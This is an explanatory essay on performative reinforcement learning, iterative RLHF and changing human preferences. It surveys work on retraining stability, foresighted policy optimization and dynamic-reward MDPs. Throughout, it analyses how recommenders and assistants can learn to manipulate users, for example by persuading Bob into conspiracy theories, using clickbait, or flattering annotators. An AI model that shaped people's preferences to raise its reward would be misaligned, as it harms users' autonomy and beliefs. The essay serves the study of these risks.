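A policy's actions can change both what people want and what they do next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended performative prediction to this case. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP with its own reward function r_π and transition rule P_π. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives chatbots and recommender systems as the standard example, because their policies affect users' preferences and therefore users' behaviour.

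Stability and optimality are defined as they are for prediction, with the policy in place of the model. Mandal and colleagues use a single-state example to show that stable and optimal policies can differ. An agent plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, where ε is a small positive number. Whenever θ is above zero, b earns more, so a developer who retrains will switch to b entirely. At θ = 0 both actions earn 1/2, so always playing b is stable. But the average reward is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which peaks at θ = 1/4 with a value of 1/2 + ε/8. Playing a occasionally makes b more valuable, much as an occasional short answer might make a user appreciate the detailed ones more. Retraining never settles on this policy, because a earns less than b in the data collected at θ = 1/4.

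### What makes retraining converge

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Their sensitivity condition limits how fast the environment responds to d:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖

This condition guarantees that a stable policy exists, but not that retraining reaches it. Under a purely linear objective, a tiny change in reward can move the best policy from always a to always b. They therefore subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², which makes the best policy change gradually as the reward changes. With S states, retraining converges to the stable policy of the penalised problem if

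λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

The bound can be very conservative. In the one-state example with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the formula requires λ above 4,800, which would make the policy play both actions almost equally regardless of their rewards. A direct calculation shows that any λ above 0.02 is enough. The example does need some penalty, because at λ = 0.01 retraining can alternate forever between θ = 0 and θ = 1/2.

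Simulations in a grid world show the same pattern. The learner steered an actor towards a goal while other simulated agents could overrule its moves. Retraining failed to converge when those agents reacted abruptly to small changes in the learner's policy. When they reacted more smoothly, retraining converged only if λ was large enough. However, the stable policy maximises the penalised objective, so it is only approximately the best for the reward itself.

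### Two answers and a person who adapts

In RLHF, the KL penalty can play the role of λ. The following example is not from these papers. An assistant gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The person comes to like whichever answer they see more often. The reward of A minus that of B is κ(2p − 1), where κ measures the strength of this influence. A's reward is half of this gap, and B's is minus half. The person is indifferent at p = 1/2.

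Suppose a developer measures the current gap perfectly and then computes the best policy as if the gap were fixed. With a uniform reference policy, the KL-regularized optimum is

new p = σ((κ/β)(2p − 1))

Retraining maps p = 1/2 to itself, so this policy is performatively stable for every κ. The slope of the right-hand side at p = 1/2 determines whether retraining returns there after a small disturbance. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, and its argument grows by 2κ/β for each unit of p, so the slope is κ/(2β). Disturbances shrink if this is below 1, which means κ/β < 2, and grow if it is above 1. At κ/β = 1.5, a policy that starts at p = 0.60 goes to 0.57, 0.56 and back towards 0.50. At κ/β = 3, it goes to 0.65, 0.71, 0.77 and eventually 0.93.

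A planner that counts its own influence instead maximises

J(p) = (κ/2)(2p − 1)² − β × KL(p, 1/2)

The first term is the average reward, p × (κ/2)(2p − 1) − (1 − p) × (κ/2)(2p − 1). The derivative is

J′(p) = 2κ(2p − 1) − β log(p/(1 − p))

If the developer treats the gap as fixed, the first term is κ(2p − 1). Including the policy's effect on the gap doubles that term, because showing A more often both collects the current gap more often and widens it. The second derivative at p = 1/2 is 4κ − 4β, so 1/2 changes from a maximum to a minimum once κ/β exceeds 1. At κ/β = 1.5, the best policies satisfy log(p/(1 − p)) = 3(2p − 1), with p at about 0.93 or 0.07.

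| κ/β | Where retraining settles | What the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 or 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 or 0.07 | 0.997 or 0.003 |

Between the two thresholds, only the planner gives the person a preference they did not have. It does so because someone with a strong preference is easier to please. If the developer then retrained repeatedly from p = 0.93 at κ/β = 1.5, p would fall to 0.78, then 0.70, and eventually return to 0.50. Both thresholds depend on κ/β, so a developer can cross either one by weakening the KL penalty, without any change in how impressionable people are.

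*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) proposes performative stability as a target for language models whose deployment shapes their later supervision. But at κ/β = 3, more than one policy is stable. Retraining settles at 0.93 or 0.07 depending on which answer led at the start, and the person's labels support either result.

Foresight helps when κ is negative, as it is for users who tire of whatever they get. When κ/β is below −2, retraining swings between mostly A and mostly B, while the planner stays at 1/2, which is also what the users would want.

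### Slow adaptation and the search for the optimum

People rarely adapt to a new assistant immediately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models gradual change by making each round's environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. It compares retraining every round with delayed retraining, which keeps each policy in place for several rounds before updating it. A third, mixed method also delays retraining but uses data from those earlier rounds as well, and it converged fastest in the paper's simulations.

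In the two-answer example, suppose the gap moves only halfway towards κ(2p − 1) each round. For positive κ, the threshold for retraining stays at κ/β = 2, but p changes more slowly. For users who tire of things (negative κ), slow adaptation helps retraining converge. At κ/β = −3, p now settles at 1/2 instead of oscillating.

Rank and colleagues assume that if one policy stays in place long enough, the environment ends up the same wherever it started. Their theory therefore covers tastes that take time to adjust but still excludes permanent changes such as Bob's.

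Another way to weaken the assumptions is to randomise among policies. Farina and Perdomo proved that mixtures of predictive models can be stable without any limit on sensitivity. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that only part of this result extends to policies. A mixture can always be made locally stable, meaning that no alternative looks better when judged by the states the deployed policies visit. But an alternative may earn much more by reaching states those policies seldom visit, and if transitions depend on the policy, every mixture can have this defect. The problem disappears when only the reward depends on the policy. In RLHF with one prompt and one response per episode, a reward that depends on the policy therefore does not by itself rule out a stable mixture.

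Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm compares the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, to estimate how a small policy change would affect total reward. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that increases this estimate. They prove that the algorithm approaches the optimum in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every state is visited often enough, and the regularizer is strong relative to the response.

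The last condition ensures that a policy with no direction of improvement is optimal. Their regularizer rewards randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. In the two-answer example, J′(1/2) is zero for every κ, but at κ/β = 1.5 the policy p = 1/2 is worse than every nearby policy. The gradient reliably identifies the optimum only when κ/β is at most 1, and in that range the planner has no reason to shape the person's preferences. Applying the method to an assistant would also require experiments to measure how much each variant changes its users.

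### A second loop, in which only the data change

In the two-answer example, the reward estimate is always correct, but the person's preferences change, so old labels go out of date. Iterative RLHF also contains a loop that runs even when preferences stay fixed and old labels stay accurate. The developer retrains the reward model on responses the policy generates, then uses the new reward model to train the next policy.

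The data loop is harmless in principle when the reward model can represent the true reward and has enough data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what happens otherwise. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes the best reply. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The follower is the reward model, whose parameters φ*(θ) best fit the labels on that policy's responses. If J is the usual KL-regularized objective, the leader's full gradient is

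dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

Standard algorithms use only the first term, and so treat the reward model as fixed. The second term, the steering term, measures how the policy's responses will change the next reward model. Without it, the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. By the time new labels correct one error, the policy may have moved on to another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

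Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective. The exact term requires inverting a very large matrix, so they approximate it. If U(x, y) is the true utility of a response and the reward model minimises squared error, the approximate correction is

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇_φ r(x, y)‖²

An overrated response gets a penalty because labels on it would lower the reward model's score, and an underrated response gets a bonus. The squared norm measures how much one label on a response would change that response's score. The exact term instead multiplies the error by the response's effect on the average score of everything the policy produces. This makes it less dependable, because it would encourage an overrated response if training on that response raised the average.

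Developers do not know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a lookahead version that uses the change in the reward model's score between successive updates. If new labels lower a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

### Testing foresighted policy optimization

In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences in place of people, favouring responses to which it assigned high probability. In each round, the policy generated eight candidate responses. Standard RLHF trained on the candidate with the highest reward, and FPO trained on the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around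 common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with known preferences against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with known preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The first comparison overstates the value of foresight. That version of FPO used the simulated person's preferences to choose among the candidates, which standard RLHF could not do, so some of its advantage may come from better information. The lookahead version did not use those preferences when choosing. Its lead is modest (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test), and its win rate falls to 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The experiment also used a single training run and judged truthfulness, although the simulated preferences rewarded probable text.

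Smaller simulations with a known utility function show more directly when collapse occurs. Standard RLHF stayed far from the best result when the reward model had two layers of 32 units and kept only the latest 50 samples. Widening the layers to 256 units or keeping every past sample largely eliminated the problem, although enlarging the store from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help. This supports the view that the data loop is dangerous mainly when the reward model is too simple or keeps too few past samples. Keeping every old label repairs this second loop but makes the first one worse, so the two are hard to treat together.

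### If true utility can move

FPO corrects errors because U stays fixed whatever the policy does. Where r differs from U, future labels will pull r back toward U, so a policy that anticipates this gains nothing lasting from a response that r overrates.

Now let utility depend on the policy, as U_θ. Differentiating the reward model's squared-error loss again, a step that Gauthier and colleagues do not take because their U is fixed, adds a further part to the steering term:

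(∂J/∂φ) × H⁻¹ × E[∇_φ r × ∂U_θ/∂θ]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss and E averages over the policy's responses. This part credits the policy for changing people so that they rate its responses more highly. In the two-answer example, r always equals U, so the error correction is zero and the whole steering term consists of this new part. Restoring it turns the developer who retrains into the planner, and lowers the threshold for leaving p = 1/2 from κ/β = 2 to κ/β = 1.

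The published correction omits this part, so with known preferences it would add no incentive to influence people. The lookahead version is less safe because it treats any rise in a response's score as evidence that the reward model had underrated it, but the score also rises when the person is coming to like that response. In the two-answer example, it would give a bonus to whichever answer's score is rising. A developer could separate the two causes by asking people who have not used the assistant to label the same pairs, since a mistake in the old reward model would show up in their labels too.

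### Repeated training on curated outputs

The data loop can change the policy dramatically even when preferences are fixed and optimization is perfect. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a relative of DPO that scores each response by its average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. When the policy supplies those responses, the scores depend on the policy. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time. If the reference policy is fixed and all the samples come from the latest policy, training near the even mixture of the three never settles once the KL coefficient falls below about 0.17. Drawing half the samples from a fixed source halves this threshold. An observer might mistake the oscillation for changing preferences.

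When the responses have a consistent ranking, the policy risks losing variety. The paper proves that if the reference policy is reset to the latest policy every round, the policy ends up always giving the top-ranked response. This resembles the way a moving reference policy accumulates past rewards.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adds a second group of people. A model's owner picks outputs to train on, the public then picks which of the new model's outputs to share, and the shared outputs go into the next round's data. Both choose by a Bradley-Terry rule with a fixed reward. If the owner and the public have some favourite outputs in common, only those remain.

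Their impossibility theorem covers any case in which the two sets of favourites differ. No repeated curation of this kind can meet all of these conditions at once:

- The owner's distinctive favourites and the public's distinctive favourites both survive.
- The owner and the public have equal influence.
- The final distribution does not depend on the initial one.

A short calculation shows where the conflict comes from. When people choose from a large pool, curation multiplies the probability of each output x by a factor proportional to e^reward. After T rounds in which both groups' choices feed back, the probability of x is proportional to

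p₀(x) × exp(T × (r_owner(x) + r_public(x)))

Every output with less than the highest total reward dies out exponentially. Two outputs can both survive only if their totals are exactly equal, and then they keep their initial proportions, so the result depends on the starting point.

The same formula also casts doubt on the paper's result that, when the two groups share no favourites, the owner decides which outputs survive and the public only chooses among them. The formula adds the two rewards, so the order in which the groups choose doesn't matter here. Suppose three outputs are worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to the owner and 0, 0.8 and 1 to the public. The second has the highest total, 1.6, and takes over even though it is neither group's favourite. The owner would have the claimed advantage if it discarded outputs outright instead of choosing good ones more often.

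More human curation does not always help when several models train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that the final effect depends on how the other models respond as well as on the direction in which people push. Its example uses a text model and an image model, but with the numbers given, repeated training would move away from the stable point the paper analyses. A simpler example, in which training does settle, shows the same effect. Suppose curation raises the text model's quality by 1 and lowers some other trait by 1. The image model reacts to that trait by producing data that lower the text model's quality by 2. The text model ends up worse by 1, even though people chose better outputs in every round.

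Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that their model holds preferences fixed, and they suggest studying preferences that change along with the outputs. The two loops would then reinforce each other. Curation removes outputs from circulation, and if people come to like what they see most often, as in the two-answer example, later labels will make the missing outputs look unwanted.

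## Whose preferences a fixed-reward method serves when preferences change

When someone's preferences change, the old and new labels can both be accurate, so better data will not show which ones should count. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. Even if the assistant knows what she wanted on both days, it still has to choose which request to follow. The choice is harder if the assistant had been soothing her worries about her health in the meantime, having learned that this satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well.

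A fixed-reward method also determines whose preferences are served. It evaluates everything by one reward function, which comes from particular people at particular times, and the developer may never have decided that those were the right people and times.

### Dynamic-reward MDPs

A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is an MDP with a set of possible reward parameters and a reward function R_θ for each of them. Its transition rule gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together:

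P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state because it can include moods and beliefs. Each R_θ assigns a reward to every action, including actions the system takes when the person has a different θ. The model can therefore represent what Bob thinks today about being shown conspiracy theories later, once he enjoys them.

For any single θ, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward under R_θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every θ that the system could bring about. Bob's case is ambiguous, as his rewards at each step show:

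| | The assistant does nothing | The assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original reward | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's reward once persuaded | −100 | +100 |

The assistant maximizes Bob's original reward by never showing him conspiracy theories, even after he has come to like them, and maximizes his later reward by always showing them, even after he has gone back to disliking them. In the formal model, Bob returns to his original views after one step without conspiracy theories, but the calculations below would be the same if persuasion were permanent.

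### How the horizon affects influence

Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of Bob's rewards over H steps, evaluating each step by the reward function he has at that step. Doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later step, or 100H − 200 in total.

| Horizon | Doing nothing | Always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
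| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If the conversation lasts three or more steps, persuading Bob is the better policy, because his objection counts once and his approval counts at every later step. If the conversation is endless and rewards are discounted, persuading him is better whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic DR-MDPs with two reward functions. The person starts with the first, the system can reach a state in which some action switches them to the second, and they can never switch back. Suppose each step is evaluated by the reward function the person has at that step, and some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the switch than any policy that never causes it. Then, for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy causes the switch.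 Causing the switch loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain from it grows with every further step, so even a tiny gain per step eventually outweighs the loss. If persuaded Bob valued the material at +11 instead of +100, persuading him would still earn more total reward over horizons of 112 steps or longer.

The theorem would apply equally to a tutor whose student comes to love mathematics, so it doesn't imply that the switch is bad. It also gives only a sufficient condition, so influence can be optimal in other cases, including with the shortest possible horizon. For example, a clickbait headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 8 for showing a trusting user clickbait, 5 for showing them real news, and 1 for showing a disillusioned user anything. A recommender that looks one step ahead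 always picks clickbait, for a total reward of 17 over ten steps. One that plans all ten steps ahead shows news until the last step, then clickbait, for a total of 53.

Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they warn that a longer horizon might let a recommender learn to form addictive habits, which takes many steps. They also construct an example in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

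A system's real horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. If the developer keeps retraining the predictor on the latest data, each round works like a step of policy iteration, a standard algorithm for long-horizon planning. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the best policy for the whole session, although it never explicitly plans beyond the next video.

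### Which objective each training method resembles

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually treat clicks or other engagement as the reward. Each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment, so these systems come close to maximising real-time reward, the objective in Bob's example.

A developer who learns a reward model once and then optimises a policy over long conversations is maximising initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining does not necessarily help, because a user whose preferences the system has preserved will express them again. Inverse reinforcement learning also maximises initial reward, provided that giving demonstrations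 does not change the demonstrator's preferences.

Maximising a person's initial reward can still lead an assistant to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward urges him into poetry and keeps him there, though he then rates that life at −10 per step.

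RLHF on completed answers can be interpreted in two ways, which draw attention to different risks. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, the annotator judges the answer only after reading all of it, when it may already have changed their mind. Training then resembles maximising final reward, and it favours flattery or false authority if these win annotators over. If each whole answer counts as a step, training resembles a myopic objective, which considers only the next answer. The timing of feedback also matters. Training a chatbot to maximise the total of ratings given after every turn would be closer to maximising real-time reward, while training it on a single rating at the end of each conversation would be closer to maximising final reward.

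Carroll and colleagues draw these parallels under three simplifying assumptions: the state reveals the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback, cognitive states change by the same rule for everyone, and training covers the states and cognitive states that occur in use. Without these assumptions, the learned reward mixes the judgements of many people at many moments and may match nobody's preferences.

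The people who give the feedback are often not the users. Training then creates an incentive to influence annotators, which affects users only if the same behaviour influences them too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that annotators usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report their own preferences. If so, RLHF mainly serves the standard in the labelling instructions, as annotators understand it. A change in a user's tastes then doesn't affect the reward unless the developer collects new data or revises the standard.

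### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for DR-MDPs. The third column of this table assumes that Bob has not yet been persuaded.

| Objective | What it rewards | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the person's reward at that step | Persuaded, if the horizon is at least 3 | Makes people easier to satisfy |
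| Final reward | Every step, by the person's reward at the end | Persuaded, even with a horizon of 1 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step, by the person's reward at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences, or sacrifices later ones, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the reward the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on improving on natural change, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
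| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | Left alone | Forbids helpful influence, and may allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, by the person's current reward | Left alone | Picks clickbait, and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | The designer may choose wrongly, and the person may still end up with another reward |
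| ParetoUD | Policies that every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as inaction | Left alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

If Bob has already been persuaded, the initial and myopic objectives keep showing him conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues propose two of the objectives in the table themselves, including ParetoUD. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. Showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps fails the requirement because it scores −300 under his original reward function, while inaction scores +30.

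ParetoUD can recommend influencing a person when all of that person's possible future selves agree on it. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future selves disagree about which career is best, but both consider staying undecided the worst outcome, as does Taylor today. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, although ParetoUD doesn't determine which.

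Such agreement is probably rare. A policy fails if any reachable reward function ranks it below inaction, even if the assistant would never bring that reward function about. If an assistant could turn its user into someone who resents all help, that hypothetical person's objections would rule out helping the actual user. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice. What counts as inaction is also unclear for a system that has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat real news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

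A better formula would not remove the need for judgement, because any objective that uses only the rewards must treat Bob the same as Diana, the reluctant exerciser, whose rewards are identical to his.

### Why adding preferences to the state is not enough

An obvious objection is that changing preferences don't require a new kind of decision process. The designer can include θ in the state, just as the state can include whether someone has eaten breakfast. The reward is then a fixed function of the original state, the person's θ and the action, and the usual theory of MDPs applies.

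The mathematical part of this objection is correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP with a chosen objective is equivalent to an ordinary MDP. Their construction includes the whole history in the state and gives a reward only at the last step, equal to the objective's score for that history. For real-time reward, the state only needs to include the current θ.

But the designer has to choose the objective first. Bob's case allows at least two fixed rewards on the enlarged state:

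R₁(θ, a) = R_θ(a)

R₂(θ, a) = R_original(a)

R₁ evaluates each action by Bob's current reward, and R₂ always uses his original one. The states, the transitions and everything Bob says or does are the same under both. Both have an optimal policy and a well-defined regret, but over a long horizon the optimal policy for R₁ always shows conspiracy theories, while the one for R₂ never does. The first policy has no regret under R₁ and a regret of 110 per step under R₂. A guarantee of low regret is therefore meaningful only given a decision about how to weigh Bob's earlier preferences against his later ones.

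Maximising R₁ can override a preference that never changes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction both before and after, yet over a long horizon an assistant that maximises R₁ keeps influencing them, because this yields 20 per step instead of 5.

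The later rewards in this example are the earlier ones plus 20, and comparisons cannot reveal that shift. The case for influence depends entirely on assuming that the two sets of rewards share a scale. Someone who accepts that assumption could reply that the person really is better off afterwards. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect the preference the person holds throughout. They add that Bob could not protect himself by exaggerating his original objection to −1,000, because once persuaded, he could exaggerate his approval just as easily.

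Instructions raise the same difficulty as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers an assistant whose reward depends on its current instruction and which maximises the total over all instructions. If it earns 1 for checking a sum and 0.6 for editing an essay, it gains by steering the user towards asking for arithmetic. The paper suggests making such an assistant unable to rank two histories with different sequences of instructions. It would still do its best at each task but have no reason to prefer easier ones. The paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Such an assistant could also still change people by accident.

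### Which preferences should count

If the mathematics doesn't determine how to weight the preferences, someone has to defend a view about which ones matter. The simplest view is that a system should do what people want now. Alice is an adult who will live with the consequences of her dinner, and an assistant that holds her to an old instruction lets her past preferences override her present ones. Serving present preferences also means the developer doesn't have to judge anyone's reasons.

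This view is most convincing when the system had no part in forming the preference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that people who repeatedly select the same kind of content may be showing an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. A user's next prompt may likewise depend partly on the assistant's previous replies. If the assistant talked Alice out of her concern for her health and then orders the fast food, it is serving a preference it helped create. Her earlier request was also an attempt to bind herself, which she cannot do if the assistant always obeys her latest instruction.

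Others would give priority to considered preferences, which are what a person would want with better information and time to reflect. This view explains why Bob's later approval should count for less if false claims persuaded him, since a better-informed Bob would presumably not want more false claims. Keswani and colleagues want an AI to follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and, in some cases, to ignore illegitimate ones. They argue that people would trust an AI more if it followed the preferences people themselves regard as ideal.

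*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls informed preferences only a partial solution, because some preference changes do not come from learning or reasoning. A person may drift into new tastes, adapt to an oppressive environment, or practise an art form to learn to appreciate it. The later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we cannot choose between them by asking which is better informed. There is also no way to ask a perfectly informed version of the person what they would prefer.

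A designer could instead give weight to every version of the person, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes for people making decisions about their own lives. Suppose the assistant must either always or never show Bob conspiracy theories. A short calculation with his rewards shows that always showing them scores higher once persuaded Bob's weight exceeds about 35%, so an assistant that weighted both versions equally would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice or keep plans consistent if the person reassesses them at every decision.

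A third group would limit influence without deciding which preferences are right. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that people generally welcome self-development, meaning change through knowledge or experience they have chosen to seek. On this paper's account, manipulation happens without people's permission, though they may know about it. A recommender that respected these meta-preferences could help someone who wants to learn to enjoy classical music and leave alone someone who doesn't. This view has the advantage of letting people choose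 how they develop.

However, a system could influence these higher-order preferences too, and then obtain permission for any action. The economist David George offers a partial answer. He argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that the higher-order ones remain a usable standard as long as they don't change along with them. Whether this would hold for someone who talks to a persuasive assistant every day is an open question. Limits on influence that use the person's life without the system as a baseline have a different weakness, because that life may include addiction or misinformation that the person would be glad to escape.

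Kanwal and Tran draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that because AI systems inevitably shape what people want, designers should govern how preferences develop. Schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. As evidence of influence at scale, Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment did not show a lasting change in values, but an assistant that someone uses for years has far more opportunity to cause one.

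Their proposed system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not regret the outcome when looking back on it.
- Bounded influence: preferences should not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
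- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob's case shows why no single constraint is enough. Once persuaded, Bob endorses what happened to him, so reflective endorsement fails to protect him. Final reward fails for the same reason. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false. If the assistant had instead used flattery to draw him into an expensive hobby, without giving him false beliefs, he might have to rely on the limit on influence for protection.

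The proposed formula for that limit can miss influence because it compares only the average preferences under the system and under the baseline. If an assistant pushed each user at random in one of two opposite directions, the average could stay the same, and the formula would then measure no influence even if every user's preferences had changed. Comparing the full distributions of preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence, would fix this.

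A more basic objection is that governing preferences gives designers power over what other people come to value, and the companies that build these systems often profit from particular preferences. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline, the permitted amount of change and the definition of an improvement are all partly normative choices. They suggest human tutors as a baseline for educational systems, and accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. They think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so simpler models of preference may be adequate when that influence is limited and brief, but not when a system keeps interacting with people and adapts to them.
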